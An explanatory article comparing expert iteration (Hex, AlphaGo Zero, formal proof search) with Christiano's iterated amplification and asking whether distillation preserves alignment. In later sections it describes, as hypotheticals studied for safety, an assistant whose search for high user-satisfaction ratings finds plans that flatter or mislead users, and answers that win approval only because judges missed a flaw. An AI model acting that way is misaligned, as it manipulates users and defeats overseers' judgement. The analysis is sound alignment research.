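# Iterated amplification and expert iteration: does distilling a stronger system preserve its alignment?

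## Expert iteration: training a model on the results of its own search

Expert iteration trains a model on the results of its own search. A slow search procedure calls the model many times to look ahead and finds better choices than the model makes alone. Training then adjusts the model to make those better choices without searching, and the adjusted model guides the next, stronger search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on the board game Hex. The AI laboratory DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games. Researchers have since used the method to train language models to write formal proofs.

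In all these cases, the only aim is to make the model stronger. The loop also matters to AI safety because Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification has the same structure, except that a person directing copies of the model replaces the search. The hope is that the model stays safe as it grows stronger. Nobody claims that expert iteration keeps a model safe, but it is much better understood, so it is the easier place to start.

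### A program that learns Hex

Hex is a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the north and south edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White wins by connecting the west and east edges. At most one player can complete a chain.

A program that plays Hex needs a *policy*, a rule that maps a position to a choice of move. Here the policy is a neural network that gives each legal move a in position s a probability, written p(a|s). The network may also give a *value estimate*, a single number for how likely the player is to win from s. It computes both in one pass without looking ahead, much as a strong player can see at a glance that a move looks right.

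*Search* is the slow alternative, in which the program generates many candidate moves, follows their consequences and chooses among them by some score. The *objective* is the quantity by which the search ranks outcomes, which in Hex is winning. The *verifier* is a check outside the model that determines whether a line of play won. In Hex, it applies the rules to the final board to see whether the chain connects the two edges, so errors in the network can't change the result. *Distillation* means training a fast model to give a slower system's results directly. A network that distills a Hex search learns to predict in one pass the move that the search needed thousands of simulated games to find.

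The search in the Hex experiments is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions by simulating games from the current one. Inside the tree, each simulation picks at every position the move with the highest value of

r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) )

Here n(s) counts the simulations that have passed through position s, n(s,a) counts those that played move a there, and r(s,a) is the sum of their results. The fraction is the move's average result so far, and the square root is a bonus for rarely tried moves, with the constant c setting its size. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position and plays random moves until the game ends, which is called a rollout. It then uses the result to update the values along the path. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. Visits accumulate on moves that keep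 winning, so the counts at the root are a fair summary of what the search has found.

### The loop, step by step

Anthony and colleagues call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. One round of their algorithm runs as follows.

1. **Sample positions.** The current network plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from those games.
2. **Search.** In each position the program runs the tree search and records the result as a training target.
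3. **Train.** Ordinary supervised learning fits a new network to the pairs of position and target. This is the distillation step.
4. **Rebuild the expert.** The new network goes into the tree search, where it guides the simulations.
5. **Repeat** from step 1 with the new network and the new search.

The positions come from the games of the weaker player, the network, because it plays far faster than the search and because its own games contain the kinds of position it will later have to handle.

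Steps 1 to 3 alone amount to imitation learning, an older technique in which a network copies a fixed teacher. Step 4 is the new part, since it makes the teacher better. In Hex it works by adding one more term to the formula that picks moves inside the tree:

w · p(a|s) / ( n(s,a) + 1 )

The term is large for moves that the network favours and the search has hardly visited, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. Early in a search, the network therefore largely determines which moves are explored. Later, the simulated results outweigh the network's preferences, so the search can correct the network's errors. Anthony and colleagues set w to 100, close to the average number of simulations per move at the root.

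A search guided by a network trained only to imitate the plain search won 97% of its games against that plain search. Calling the network halved the search's speed, but using the same computation for more simulations would have helped much less, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. A later version of the program added a value estimate, which made the search stronger again. The estimate was trained on the outcomes of the network's own games because games at the expert's strength would have taken too much computation.

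How fast the loop improves depends on how much stronger the search is than the network it is built around, and on how much of that gap the training step closes. The size of the gap caps what the network can gain in a round.

The original form of the algorithm discards its data after each round and trains afresh. An "online" form, which keeps the expert's moves from earlier rounds and can therefore use shorter rounds, did substantially better. Both forms learned faster than REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a network from game results without any search, and they learned stronger policies. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, then the most recent publicly released champion of the Computer Games Olympiad, with each side running 10,000 iterations of its search per move. The games were played on a 9×9 board, smaller than the boards usual in tournaments, and the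 paper left open how well the method would scale.

### What exactly the network copies

Step 2 leaves a choice open: what should the program record as "the result" of a search? The obvious answer is the move that the search chose. If b is the move with the most visits, the loss in position s is then

L(chosen move) = −log p(b|s)

which is small when the network gives b a high probability. Anthony and colleagues proposed recording the whole distribution of visits instead. With n(s) simulations in total, the loss becomes

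L(visit counts) = −Σₐ [ n(s,a) / n(s) ] · log p(a|s)

The sum runs over all legal moves, and training pushes the network's probabilities towards the shares of visits that the moves received.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the search splits 10,000 visits between two moves in each of two positions, 5,100 to 4,900 in the first and 9,800 to 200 in the second. In both, the network puts 90% of its probability on the less visited move. The chosen-move loss is 2.30 in both cases, although the first mistake hardly matters and the second may lose the game. The visit-count loss exceeds its lowest possible value by about 0.53 in the first position and 2.16 in the second. The more serious mistake therefore counts about four times as much, and a network of limited size will use its capacity on the decisions that matter.

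Another reason to keep the full distribution is specific to expert iteration. The network goes back into the search, where the probabilities it assigns to all moves, including those the current expert would never play, steer the simulations. The chosen-move target contains no information about how those other moves compare.

After training on 100,000 searched positions, the two kinds of network predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move target and 47.7% for visit counts. But the visit-count network was stronger by 50±13 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four. Two networks can therefore agree with the search equally often and still differ in how well they play, because their strength depends on which positions they disagree on.

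### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used the same loop at a far larger scale, with roughly 100,000 times as much training computation by the estimate of Anthony and colleagues. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions, and they began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs,

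(p, v) = f(s)

where p is the vector of move probabilities and v, between −1 and 1, is the network's prediction of the winner. Its weights start out random.

The program also drops rollouts, which Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe as "fast, random games" that other Go programs play out to guess a winner. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and v takes the place of the random game's result. Inside the tree each simulation picks the move that maximizes

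Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √( Σ_b n(s,b) ) / ( 1 + n(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is the average of all the evaluations from simulations below move a. The rest of the formula has the same role as the network's bonus in Hex. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and turns the visit counts into a distribution π over moves. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves with probability proportional to their visit counts, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move.

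When a game ends, the program scores the board and stores, for every position in the game, the search distribution π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then minimizes

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a|s) · log p(a|s) + k · ‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The middle term is the visit-count loss used for Hex. The last term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. In it, θ is the weights and k is a small constant.

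Each iteration of AlphaGo Zero produces 25,000 games of self-play, and training draws on the latest 500,000. A newly trained network starts generating the games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. Anthony and colleagues skipped this test because it would have taken too much computation, and found they didn't need it. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

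### Where the loop comes to rest

Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes in a policy and returns a better one. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains why this works in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. The search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest estimated values, which improves the policy as long as the estimates are accurate enough. If the estimates are bad, the search visits the wrong moves most.

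Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, made the operator precise. They showed that the visit distribution approximates the policy y that maximizes

Σₐ Q(s,a) · y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

KL(p, y) measures how far y departs from the network's own policy p. The search therefore behaves like a compromise between taking the moves with the best values and staying near what the network already plays. The weight λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows, roughly as one over its square root, so a longer search leans more on the values and less on the network. The solution has a simple form,

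y(a) = λ · p(a) / ( α − Q(s,a) )

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

The loop stops when the search leaves the network's policy unchanged, so that y(a) = p(a). By this formula, that happens when λ / (α − Q(s,a)) equals 1 for every move to which the network gives any probability, which means that all those moves have the same value, α − λ. A network that always leaves some probability on inferior moves can only approach this point, by pushing that probability towards zero round after round. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes AlphaGo Zero in these terms, as converging towards a fixed point of its policy improvement operator.

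Play at a fixed point may still be imperfect, because it depends on the value estimates, which may be wrong, and on which moves the search tries. Grill and colleagues point out that training improves the target only for moves that the search has sampled at least once, so a good move with a tiny probability can go undiscovered. AlphaGo Zero counters this by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities at the root, which gives every move a chance of being tried. AlphaGo Zero had not reached the fixed point when training ended, since the network was still rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it.

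### How the winner corrects the network

The policy term in the loss does not include z, the winner of the game, so that term trains the network to copy the search whether the search is right or wrong. The winner enters the loss through the value term and affects the policy only through the next search, which uses the updated value estimates.

Suppose the network overrates a certain kind of corner position, giving it a v of 0.8 when the player who has it usually loses. The search will steer towards such positions, visits will pile up on the moves that lead there, and the policy term will train the network to play those moves more often. With the policy term alone, each round would entrench the mistake. But the value term trains v on the results of the self-play games, which come from outside the network. The games now reach these corner positions often, and the stored results for the player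 who has them are mostly −1, so the value term pulls v down. In the next round, Q falls for the moves that lead to the corner, the search visits them less, and the policy term trains the network to play them less often.

In Hex the objective enters even sooner, because every rollout ends in a finished game with a real winner. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts, and with them most of these real results. It still gets them from the outcomes of whole games, the occasional simulation that reaches the end of a game, and the test match that a new network has to win.

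Even in Go, the training objective differed slightly from the intended one. The program trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring because the scoring rules that humans use don't give a well-defined result if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The official matches used Chinese rules, so Tromp-Taylor scoring was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. The two were close enough that the difference did no visible harm, but few tasks outside games have a proxy this close.

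### The same loop for language models

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, proofs are written in a formal language and a small trusted program verifies every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's design to Lean. In their system, AlphaProof, a network proposes proof steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, a tree search uses both outputs, and Lean confirms the result. Mathematics has no starting position from which self-play could reach every other problem, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove.

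Much work on language models uses a simpler version without a search tree. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a verifier discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used this method in *ProofOptimizer* to teach a model to shorten long machine-written proofs. They started with 145,000 proofs. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean discarded the invalid ones. The shortest valid version became a training example if it was at most 80% as long as the original. The next round started from the shortened proofs. On proofs from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, a single attempt by the model cut the length by an average of 17.6% before the first round, and by 33.4%, 45.1% and 49.0% after one, two and three rounds.

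In this experiment, the verifier and the objective are separate. Lean checks whether each proof is valid, and token count ranks the valid ones. Neither depends on the model's own opinion. The objective is applied before training starts, when it determines which attempts the model will train on, so no value estimate is needed to convey it to the model.

In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on undergraduate problems in optimization theory. The loss is the average of −log p(a|s) over the steps of verified proofs, which is the chosen-move loss from Hex with proof steps in place of moves. After two rounds, the model's success rate on a 400-problem test had risen from 13.25% to 28.75% at the smallest search budget, and from 32% to 50% at a budget 32 times as large. Fine-tuning the same starting model directly on formalized textbook proofs had made it worse. Li and colleagues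 attribute this to the style of the textbook proofs, whose steps were valid but unlike anything the model could use well in its own search, whereas proofs it had found itself were by definition within its reach. The gains shrank with each round, as one would expect of a loop approaching a fixed point, though Li and colleagues also attribute this to the difficulty of the remaining problems.

Some verifiers are less strict than Lean. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a project that trains a model to write formal specifications of programs, each attempt is a chain in which the model writes a specification, compiles it and repairs it, up to 16 times. The model uses a judge's reasons for rejecting an output in the next repair. Three rounds produced 12,225 chains, of which 4,960 passed. The loop is the same, but a judge can be wrong about a specification, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner without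 error. Any output the judge wrongly passes becomes training data.

If a model learns to reproduce a stronger system's answers, does it inherit both that system's capability and its alignment, in the sense of trying to do what its overseers want? If it does inherit the capability, does the case for its alignment still hold?

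## Iterated amplification: training a model on a person assisted by its copies

Expert iteration needs something outside the model to score results, such as the rules of Hex or the Lean proof checker. Most tasks have no such check. For some, a person can supply the signal by labelling images or saying which of two answers is better. But nobody can reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system by looking it over, or keep track of everything that happens on a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". One could wait to see how well the transit system works, but then each training example would take ten years.

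In practice, people use a proxy. For example, users' reported satisfaction is easy to measure and tends to correlate with long-term benefit to society, which is very hard to measure. But if training optimizes strongly for these ratings, a system that manipulates its users can score higher than one that helps them.

Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for getting a training signal without such a proxy. It assumes that a person who can't do or judge a whole task can still break it into smaller parts, and can do the smallest parts alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses defending a computer network as an example. A person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how the two might interact, and can also tell whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. Iterated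 amplification would combine many small judgments like these into a training signal for the whole task.

### One round, with a personal assistant

Suppose the goal is to build an AI personal assistant. H, the person overseeing the training, first trains a model, A[0], to do the job as H would. Suppose A[0] learns to do it nearly as well as H. A[0] then has no ability that H lacks, but it is much faster, and many copies of it can run at once.

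H does the job again with help from copies of A[0]. One copy finds a time for the client's weekly team meeting, another orders lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. H decides what to ask them and combines their answers. H and the copies, treated as one decision-maker, are the amplified system, written Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slow and expensive, but its decisions should be better than those of H or A[0] alone.

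The next step is to distill this system into a new model, A[1]. H then works with copies of A[1], A[2] learns from that larger system, and so on. The whole scheme is one line, repeated:

A ← Distill( Amplify(H, A) )

Unlike expert iteration, iterated amplification uses no score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. When H compares two transit systems, one copy may estimate the costs and another may work out how well each design serves particular groups of users, but H still has to decide how much money better service is worth. The model is supposed to learn that value judgment along with the skill. Since each copy acts as H would, Christiano hopes that the amplified system still tries to do what H wants, and that a model trained to reproduce its results does too.

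### People consulting people

It helps to ask what the model would become if every distillation were perfect. A[0] answers as H would alone. If H always consults k copies, A[1] answers as H would with k assistants who are each as good as H. A[2] answers as H would with k assistants who each have k assistants of their own. After n rounds the model stands in for a tree of

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

people. With ten assistants each, four rounds give a tree of 11,111. Yet H never has to manage more than ten copies at a time, because each copy already contains the result of all the earlier rounds.

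Christiano calls the unlimited version of this tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the machine's help. Nobody could build HCH, but it defines the loop's target, so one can ask whether that target is any good before asking how closely training approaches it.

One doubt is how much such a tree could work out. Each person in it has limited time, perhaps a day, and starts out knowing nothing about the problem except the question passed down to them. Christiano once guessed that ten levels of people, with ten assistants each and a day of work per person, might be roughly enough to develop general relativity starting without calculus. That comes to about three million years of work, and Christiano acknowledged that most people were less optimistic.

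### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the role of H. Each question comes with a context, such as a graph or a table of function values. The model receives the whole context, while H receives only the question. H can ask "primitive questions" about single facts, such as whether an edge joins two vertices, and immediately get correct answers. All its other subquestions go to the model, which initially answers at random.

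Four processes run in parallel.

1. **Record H at work.** H answers sampled questions by asking subquestions, reading the replies and giving a final answer. The program stores every step.
2. **Train a stand-in for H.** A second network, H′, learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. **Generate answers.** H′ and the model together answer many more questions. This time the program stores only the question and the final answer.
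4. **Distill.** The model trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

H′ saves H's time because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve the task. It has to keep learning because the replies it combines change as the model improves.

| Task | Question | How H breaks it up | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after up to 63 applications of a permutation of 64 elements? | Do half the applications, then the other half | 7,000 |
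| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Evaluate y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | Put 0 in the first open place, then 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges? | Find the first vertex on the way, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |
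| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |

A small permutation shows how one of these decompositions works. Let σ send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after 13 applications, written σ¹³(1). For odd numbers H uses the rule

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ( σᵏ( σᵏ(x) ) )

With k = 6, H splits the 13 applications into two blocks of 6 and one single application. H asks the model for σ⁶(1) and gets 3, then asks for σ⁶(3) and gets 5. The last step, σ(5), is a primitive question with the answer 2. H gives 2 as the final answer, and the original question and this answer become a training pair.

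By this time the model must already be good at sixth powers. It learned them from σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x)), and it learned cubes from answers that H built from primitive questions without the model's help. Without training in between, the rule would save no lookups, because a program that followed it all the way down would look up σ 13 times, the same as applying σ step by step. With the trained model, the answer takes two calls to the model and one lookup.

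The same structure carries errors from easier problems to harder ones. If the model gets 95% of sixth powers right, H will get only about 90% of thirteenth powers right, because H needs two correct sixth powers for each one. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in training. At each level of difficulty, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, and the model always trailed the amplified system it was learning to imitate.

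On all five tasks, the model came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers. It needed modestly more training steps, and about twice as much computation per question because the amplified system had to generate the answers first. H handled only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, whereas supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. The model still trained on a very large number of examples, but H′ and the model's own copies produced them.

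Christiano and colleagues acknowledged how much they had simplified the experiment. They used a program in place of the person, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. All the tasks had known solutions, which made progress easy to measure but excluded the kind of task the method is meant for. The training questions also covered every subquestion that H might ask, which the designer would have to arrange on a real task. OpenAI said in its announcement that the team had left people out because they would have introduced complications, and that it planned to include them later.

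### What happens to the decomposition

The training pair for σ¹³(1) contains only the question and the answer, not the two blocks of 6. As Christiano and colleagues put it, "The hierarchical decomposition itself is discarded as an artifact of training", and the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it. A model could answer σ¹³(1) by recognizing that 1 lies on a cycle of five elements, so 13 applications have the same effect as 3. This method is better than H's, but it gives the same answer, so the loss is the same.

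Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important to the method's usefulness. People can often divide a problem into parts, but solving the parts separately may be far less efficient than treating the problem as a whole, and a model tied to H's steps would be similarly inefficient. The freedom also gives people who trust the steps less reason to trust the model. In the amplified system, a person chose each subquestion and read each reply, but the distilled model was trained only on the resulting answers, so a record of the steps doesn't show how the model reaches its own answers.

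### Imitating the amplified system or seeking its approval

In the 2018 experiment, distillation meant imitation. The amplified system gave an answer y to a question Q, and training minimized −log p(y|Q), the chosen-move loss from Hex with answers in place of moves. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers of its own and the amplified system judges them. If R(Q,y) is the rating that H and the copies give to an answer, training maximizes the model's average rating,

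J = Σ_y p(y|Q) · R(Q,y)

Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to work in this second way, with a learned reward function in place of the ratings themselves.

The two formulas reward different things. Imitation rewards only answers that the amplified system would have given, while reinforcement learning rewards any answer that gets a high rating. Some of these answers will be better than anything H and the copies could have written, since people can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced. Others will get high ratings only because the judges missed a flaw, and training reinforces those just as strongly. The rating is then a proxy again, although a group of assistants should be harder to fool than one person.

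Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on short passages from books. Labellers either wrote summaries for the model to imitate or chose the better of two summaries by the model. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 choices did about as well as imitation with 10,000 written summaries. With twice as many labels for each method, reinforcement learning was clearly better. Labellers also made choices three times as fast as they wrote summaries. People can judge a summary of a short passage without help, so these results are evidence about efficiency, not about how often a model learns to exploit its judges. The difference in efficiency explains why developers would be reluctant to rely on imitation alone.

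### Can real tasks be broken up?

Christiano and colleagues argue that the loop requires very little of the copies. They don't have to work efficiently, because the model still has something to learn if ten of them together do 10% better than one. They can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that people could do in parallel. Human organizations often do much better than individuals even though they have to manage careers and conflicting interests, which the copies don't have.

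The book project tested this with real people and whole novels. Wu and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books averaged more than 100,000 words. They therefore used a fixed rule to cut each book into pieces. The model summarized every piece, then summarized groups of those summaries, until one summary was left. Labellers helped train the model at every level but saw only the text it was summarizing at that step. This let them correct the summary of a whole book without reading the book. Otherwise, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

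Wu and colleagues then had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, as did some of the human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any single step, because mistakes accumulated from level to level.

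Some of the mistakes came from the decomposition. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance, but the model was given only the passage. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through small details scattered across a book. No single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the book's summary. A better rule for dividing the book might prevent the first kind of error, but it's hard to see how it would prevent the second. The project also didn't carry out the full scheme, since it never trained one model to go straight from book to summary.

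Ought (2020), a non-profit that studied decomposition, met the same difficulty when it used people instead of models. An expert read a film review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review then assessed one step of the argument each, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. Over 49 reviews, accuracy was 55% for bare claims, 65% for claims with quotations and 69% for claims with both quotations and subclaims. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and other choices lowered the last figure to 59% or 55%. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation.

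Much stronger language models haven't removed the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and answer each one. People took over the subtasks on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined the results. This raised people's accuracy over working unaided by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on factual questions that call for a search. It made no difference on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and missed whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. The samples were small, with about ten questions from each deception set. The failure still matters, because detecting deception is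 one of the main things that overseers of AI systems would want help with.

Even if every part has a correct answer, combining the answers can go wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that assess the safety of other AI systems. Suppose five studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, it may be close to one in ten. Someone who sees only the five conclusions can't tell which case applies. Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, since they have the same weights and training data. The paper concludes that existing methods of breaking up such judgments may not work, because none has a good way to combine correlated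 evidence.

These results support decomposition for tasks whose parts make sense separately, but they give little support to the more general claim on which the scheme depends. *General relativity from a tree of beginners* would require decomposition to work for nearly everything. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks can be usefully decomposed as an open question.

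### Recent versions of the loop

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. By then, researchers had begun to run similar loops on language models, but without a person directing the copies.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, amplified a model by having several copies discuss a problem over multiple rounds. They then trained the model to prefer the reasoning that led to the majority's answer over the minority's reasoning. They report a gain of 21.51% on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, for the model working alone, and of 16.3% on GPQA, a set of science questions not used in training. This is good evidence that a model can learn to do alone some of what its copies achieve together. But the method also uses the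 majority's answer in place of H's judgment of what counts as a good answer, so it cannot correct a mistake that most of the copies share.

*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) applies the idea to a group of different models. They produce answers jointly, each model trains on the joint answers, and the improved models form the next group. The company Deep Cogito calls its training method iterated distillation and amplification, which is Christiano's term. The model card for *Cogito v1 preview* describes the method as an alignment strategy, but *Cogito v2 Preview* describes the same loop as AlphaGo Zero's, in which a search makes discoveries that go back into the model, and gives chess, Go and poker programs as the precedents.

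Other projects skip distillation and keep the decomposition. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model splits a problem into self-contained questions and sends each to a fresh call that never sees the whole problem, much like a person low down in HCH. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) goes further and trains a model to delegate, using 2,479 dialogues from artificial chains of tasks in which the model solves one task and hands the next to a new copy of itself. A model trained this way has to run every call each time it is used, which is the computation that distillation was supposed to remove. However, the handoffs stay on record, so a person can check what each copy received and returned.

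## How the two procedures differ, and cases that fall between them

In most recent versions of the loop, no person directs the copies. How much is lost without one depends on what the person contributed. One way to find out is to compare iterated amplification with expert iteration, which never had a person in that role.

| | Expert iteration | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the amplified system better than the model | A search tries many options and favours those that score well | A person splits a question into parts and combines the copies' answers |
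| Where the objective sits | In a score from outside the model, such as the winner of a game | In the person's choice of subquestions and the weight given to each reply |
| What corrects errors | Outcomes, such as finished games and failed proofs | The person's own knowledge, and any conflict between replies that the person notices |
| Who can inspect the process | Anyone can check the score, but the search gives no reasons for its choices | The person reads every question and reply, but can't see how a copy arrived at its reply |

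The most important difference is how errors get corrected. When AlphaGo Zero overrates a position, it plays towards that position and loses, and the losses lower its estimate. Suppose instead that all of H's copies overestimate the cost of running a tram line by a factor of two. H asks one of them about costs, receives a plausible figure and recommends buses. No tram line is run, so nobody observes the real cost, and the next model learns the mistake from H's answer. H can catch the mistake only by knowing enough to doubt the figure or by noticing that two replies conflict.

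Commenters on Christiano's 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, discussed this difference. Someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so a finished simulation always carries some information about the real objective. Copies answering each other's questions have no such signal. One commenter objected that the copies' answers also rest on something real, because eventually a person has to answer without consulting a copy. The reply was that this helps while the program collects training data, but not while the amplified system works out an answer. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

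Iterated amplification is easier to inspect than expert iteration. The human, H, reads questions and answers in ordinary language and can drop a subquestion that serves the wrong purpose. In expert iteration, the 1,600 simulations behind a move in Go produce only visit counts and values, with no reasoning for a person to dispute.

The two procedures differ less in where their objectives come from than the table suggests. When distillation uses reinforcement learning, H and the copies rate the model's answers, so iterated amplification has a numerical score too. But that score depends on what H wants, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what anyone wants.

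### The fixed-point argument

Christiano's post explains why a loop borrowed from a Go program might help with safety at all. Reinforcement learning optimizes a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's loop suggests another approach, which starts from a way of improving a policy and applies it until it changes nothing more. If F stands for one round of amplification and distillation, then

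A[n+1] = F( A[n] )

and the loop comes to rest at a model A* for which F(A*) = A*. Suppose that A[0] is aligned and that F turns every aligned model into another aligned model. Then A[1] is aligned, so A[2] is aligned, and so on for as long as the loop runs. The fixed point itself plays no part in this reasoning. It explains how strong the model could become, while the safety of the result depends entirely on whether F preserves alignment in every round.

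Christiano thinks tree search towards a simple goal in the real world fails this test. Suppose an assistant that tries to help its users is amplified with a search through thousands of plans for those with the highest reported user satisfaction. Some of the plans it selects work by flattering or misleading the user, and the assistant would never have proposed them unaided. Distillation then trains the next assistant to propose them directly. The same kind of search is harmless in Go because winning is all anyone wants from the program.

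Christiano thought that letting a model "think longer" might preserve its alignment. The amplified system applies the model many times to the same problem, for example by having it update a set of notes, without ranking the results by an outside goal. If the model already "wants" to be aligned in some sense, it may use the extra thought to work out what its overseers would want, and so become both smarter and more aligned. Christiano offered this as a possibility to study, and said the starting policy would have to be close enough to aligned.

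A made-up example shows how much depends on that requirement. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain question with probability p. Amplification asks three copies independently and takes the majority's answer, and distillation is perfect. One round then changes p to

3p² − 2p³

which has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. If p starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 over five rounds. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.03. The loop makes the model surer of whatever it already tended to say, and the correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. If the question is whether a plan would deceive the user, a model that is usually right becomes almost always right, and a model that is usually wrong becomes almost always wrong.

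Longer thinking can do more than voting can, since a model that reasons step by step may find its own mistake. But the model still has only its own standards for deciding what counts as a mistake, and H is meant to supply a standard from outside the model.

### Deep Cogito

When Deep Cogito released five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in April 2025, it called its version of iterated amplification "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". The company uses amplification to mean procedures that usually take more computation, such as writing out reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. Its description does not mention a person who splits questions or weighs replies.

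Whether such a loop preserves alignment depends on how it picks the better answers. If it checks them against known solutions, it is expert iteration. If it samples many responses and keeps the most common one, it behaves like the vote among three copies. If it gets better answers by reasoning longer, it comes closest to Christiano's "think longer" and depends on the starting model in the same way. Deep Cogito uses the method in all domains but doesn't explain how it decides which answers are better when they can't be checked.

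The company argues for the method by saying that a model trained on human data, or on a larger model's answers, can't become much more capable than its source, whereas this loop has no such limit. Christiano also wanted a training signal for tasks that people can't judge unaided. But the company's argument is about capability, and a model can surpass its overseers without trying to do what they want.

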